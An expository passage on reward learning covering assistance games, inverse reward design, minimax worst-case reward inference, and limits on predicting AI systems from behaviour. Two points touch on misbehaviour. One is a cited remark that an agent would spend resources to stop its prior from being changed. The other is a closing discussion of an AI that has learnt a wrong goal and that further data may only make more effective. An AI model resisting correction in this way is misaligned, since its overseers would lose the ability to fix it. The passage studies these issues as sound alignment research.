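Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in a navigation task. An expert's direct route showed the robot where the highest reward was but little else, while an instructive route through several good areas gave it a better estimate of the whole reward. They advise designers to expect people to teach this way. A program that treats teaching as expert behaviour has the wrong behavioural model, with the consequences described earlier.

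Teaching can even distinguish between rewards that ordinary behaviour never would. Suppose the person and the friend agree that waiting at home for one extra period means "start me in the café tomorrow". Under either reward, waiting lowers the total reward by 0.9. Under Reward 1, the better start adds 1, so the person waits. Under Reward 2, starting in the café is much worse, so they don't. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, because the person is no longer acting as if alone. Cooperation alone would not be enough, because a friend who didn't know about the agreement would take the wait for one of the person's usual mistakes.

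Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation, because the calculation must cover every rule by which the human could turn a reward into an action, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human acted to teach the robot, the robot interpreted those actions as teaching, and the human did better as a result.

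### When asking doesn't help

A robot in an assistance game asks a question only if the answer might improve its choice. Suppose it can cross a patch of unfamiliar red ground or take a detour that reduces its reward by 4. It thinks crossing has a 3% chance of a 100-point penalty and otherwise no penalty. The expected penalty for crossing is therefore 3, less than for the detour. If asking has a penalty of 1 and reveals whether crossing is penalized, the expected penalty for asking and then choosing the better route is 1 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.12, so the robot asks.

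If the person would give the same answer either way, asking carries a penalty of 1 and the robot learns nothing from it. The robot therefore crosses without asking, as it would if it were certain that crossing carried a penalty of 3, so its uncertainty does not make it more careful. Such cases are unavoidable when the person's rationality is unknown, because a reward and its opposite can predict the same words as well as the same actions.

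An assistance game therefore guarantees the best average result for the given prior, provided that both players follow the optimal joint strategy. It does not limit the loss if the true reward had a low probability under the prior. Correcting the prior later may also be difficult. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that an agent whose goals depend on such a prior would give up resources to stop anyone changing it, even though the change would not affect its predictions.

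### A written reward as evidence

The doubt about the red ground could have arisen even if someone had written the robot's reward by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later drives straight into lava, because her reward function contains nothing sensible about it.

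They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. Their model of a designer is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training),

where the true return is what Alice really gets from the behaviour that her written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. With no lava in training, a true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it give the same return there, so Alice would have been equally likely to write the same function in either case. The robot's probabilities for the value of lava therefore stay at the prior.

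The exact calculation is slow because the robot has to work out how well every reward Alice might have written would have performed. A faster approximation takes the behaviour her function produces in training, treats it as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy learning on them. All the limits on what demonstrations reveal then also apply to the written function.

A robot that knows the value of lava is uncertain can still drive through it. If −10, 0 and 10 are equally likely, the average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average return treats lava like dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with risk-averse planning. In their simulated tests, the robot avoided lava even when Alice had built no feature to detect it, and did substantially better than one that took her function literally. When some ground looked like grass to one sensor and like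 the target to another, the robot went to the target on which both agreed, because the two sensors had always agreed in training.

A robot can be cautious about uncertain rewards in several ways. The robot in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) learns the value of each terrain from demonstrations and avoids terrain whose value is very uncertain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting 100 times the variance. Planning for the worst sample can miss unlikely disasters, since 100 samples have a 37% chance of omitting one that the robot considers 1% likely. The variance penalty applies to unexpectedly high rewards as well as low ones, so the robot chooses ground that is certainly worth 0 over ground worth either 1 or 9.

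Planning for the lowest return has another problem, which a choice between two routes of equal length illustrates.

| Route | Return under reward A | Return under reward B | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0 | −100 | −50 | −100 | 1 |
| Red ground | −10 | −99 | −54.5 | −99 | 10 |

Both routes have low returns under reward B, so reward B determines the lowest return of each, and the robot takes the red ground. Adding 100 to both returns under reward B doesn't change the decisions of a person with that reward, but it makes the robot switch to the dirt. The robot's choice therefore depends on a constant that the person's choices between these routes cannot reveal. The constant cancels in regret, which compares the routes under the same reward.

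### Limiting the worst loss

Lazzati and Metelli base a general framework on this kind of comparison, and it needs no probabilities. It can use any feedback that a developer can translate into a constraint on the reward, even an unusual statement such as "this step is worth 80% of that whole trajectory". The loss L(r, x) depends on the true reward r and the developer's choice x, which might be a policy for a new environment, an estimate of how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, or a reward function.

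The developer finds the largest loss that each choice could have under any feasible reward, and picks the choice for which this is smallest, which is the minimax choice. The loss that remains is

I = min over x of [max over feasible r of L(r, x)].

Lazzati and Metelli call the quantity I the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is small, the remaining ambiguity is tolerable even when the use fails the strict test of Skalse and colleagues. If it is too large, the developer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

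Suppose a developer wants to know how much better policy 1 is than policy 2, and the difference in return ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 across the feasible rewards. An estimate of x could be too high by as much as x + 0.2 or too low by as much as 0.6 − x. These are equal when x = 0.2, so the minimax estimate is 0.2 and its worst-case error is 0.4. A developer who picked an arbitrary feasible reward might report 0.6 when the true difference was −0.2, an error of 0.8.

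The same feedback is more informative if the developer only has to choose one of the policies. Choosing policy 1 loses at most 0.2, and choosing policy 2 loses at most 0.6. Choosing policy 1 with 75% probability and policy 2 otherwise reduces the worst expected loss to 0.15, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. So the developer can make a fairly safe choice without knowing which policy is better.

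The framework requires a limit on the size of rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli restrict them to values between 0 and 1. Without a limit, shaping could make starting in the café arbitrarily better or worse than starting at home, and the friend's worst-case loss would be unbounded whatever the friend chose.

### A useful reward that cannot be the true one

The minimax choice of a reward function can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose a guest loves either tea or coffee, and the host doesn't know which.

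| Drink | If the guest loves tea | If the guest loves coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Juice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A machine with either of these rewards serves the guest's supposed favourite and may lose 1. A machine whose reward ranks juice highest never loses more than 0.5, although juice is certainly not the guest's favourite. Averaging the two rewards doesn't produce such a reward, because juice can then at best tie with the others. The main result of an earlier version of Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) was that choosing a reward from outside the set of possible rewards can work better than choosing arbitrarily from inside it. A reward chosen this way is only a tool for choosing actions and doesn't describe the guest's preferences.

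The benefit of the minimax choice depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the minimax choice can at most halve the worst error of an arbitrary feasible reward. For planning, the gain can be much larger. When the data are an optimal policy, the feasible set includes the all-zero reward, and a machine that plans with that reward may do anything. Planning in the same environment with a reward under which only the observed policy is optimal causes no loss, whichever feasible reward is true.

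### Computing the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in return between two policies. It accepts demonstrations with a stated limit on how suboptimal they are, comparisons of trajectories, and comparisons of policies, such as a judgment of which of two people drives better. It first uses samples to estimate how often each policy takes each step. It then searches the feasible set for the smallest and largest difference in return. These searches are convex optimisation problems, which computers can solve reliably. The algorithm reports the midpoint of the range as its estimate and half the width as the worst-case error.

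With enough data and computation, the true error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, with any probability below 1 that the developer chooses. The algorithm also reports the uninformativeness to within ε. The number of samples that guarantees this grows in proportion to H⁵/ε², ignoring other factors, where H is the number of steps in the task. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by four, and doubling H multiplies it by 32.

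The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with a margin. No reward has this margin if the developer declares a demonstrator perfectly optimal, because no policy can outperform an optimal one. The developer therefore has to allow the demonstrator to be at least slightly suboptimal, and the guarantee requires more data as the margin shrinks.

In an illustrative experiment, a simulated person named Alice valued balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The objects lay along a three-lane road. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm six pieces of feedback and had it estimate how much more Alice would like an agent that always steered right than one that always steered left. The true answer was 0.39. The feasible rewards gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward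 would have had a worst-case error of 1.64.

The actual error was only 0.19, but a user who didn't know the true answer could not have been sure which agent Alice preferred. This is a weak result for six pieces of feedback about three unknown numbers, though the algorithm does report how weak it is. The experiment used exact policies and dynamics, so it did not test the guarantee for sampled data. The ICLR 2026 version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, adds simulations of the algorithm.

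### When the worst case is far-fetched

A single strange reward can dominate a worst-case choice. Suppose the difference in return between two policies is between −0.2 and 0.6 under every plausible reward, but −10 under one strange feasible reward. Including that reward lowers the minimax estimate from 0.2 to −4.7. A Bayesian who gave it a probability of 0.1% would lower an estimate of 0.2 by only 0.01.

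Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they don't assume that anyone knows such probabilities. Their method also gives a worst-case error of 5.3 here, so the developer can see that the estimate is unreliable. The developer can then collect more feedback or make a stronger assumption about the person. For example, treating a demonstrator as perfect instead of nearly perfect shrinks the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this replaces a measurable error with a misspecification error that nobody can measure. If no realistic assumption makes the worst-case loss small enough, they conclude that the data are inadequate for the intended use.

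This approach works well when a serious mistake is much worse than a missed opportunity. But the developer still has to decide which rewards to admit, which resembles choosing a crude prior that treats each reward as either possible or impossible. The guarantee fails if the true reward is outside the set. Admitting every reward doesn't solve the problem, because with no assumptions about the person's rationality, even the best choice can only guarantee that regret won't exceed half its largest possible value.

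### Predicting an AI system in a new environment

People who want to predict an AI system from its behaviour have a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts with assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows the AI's goal, which gives outcomes a value between 0 and 1, and the AI chooses whatever it expects to achieve the highest value. The AI is also "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment. The observer doesn't know what the AI would expect in other environments.

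Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Some patients will also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. The table gives the recovery rates that two possible internal models predict for these patients.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Internal model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the training data perfectly, but an AI with model 1 chooses B and an AI with model 2 chooses A.

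The data still limit the difference between the treatments. In training, 40% of patients have this blood pressure naturally. All of them recover with treatment B, and half recover with treatment A. Nobody has observed the other 60% at this level. If the AI expects all of that 60% to recover with A and none with B, the overall recovery rates are 80% for A and 40% for B, so B's lead is −0.4. If it expects the opposite, the rates are 20% and 100%, and the lead is 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. The minimax estimate of B's lead would be 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.6.

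The observer can rule out treatment A only if B's lead must be positive. With the same recovery rates, this would happen if more than two thirds of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. Data from several environments can also narrow the limits. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what. Information about the new population helps somewhat. If the AI knows that 90% of its new patients have this blood pressure, B's lead among them is between −0.55 and 1.

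The bounds also depend on assumptions about the AI. If its predictions for the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the original range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. The AI may also have learnt a goal that only resembles the intended one. If it pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure counts a patient as healthy, the bounds on B's lead are −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the bounds are −1 and 1, which any AI would satisfy.

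Some questions about an AI remain open even when its goal is known. Under a common definition of fairness, a patient would do equally well if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues examine whether an AI expects this of its decisions. The differences in outcome that the AI might expect, given its behaviour, always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI regards its decisions as unfair or as close to fair.

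These results make it hard to infer an AI system's goals from a surprising choice. If the medical AI gives treatment A to patients on the second drug, it may be pursuing their recovery using model 2, or pursuing some other goal using model 1. In the first case, developers could correct it with data about the second drug. If it has the wrong goal, however, the same data might only make it better at pursuing that goal.
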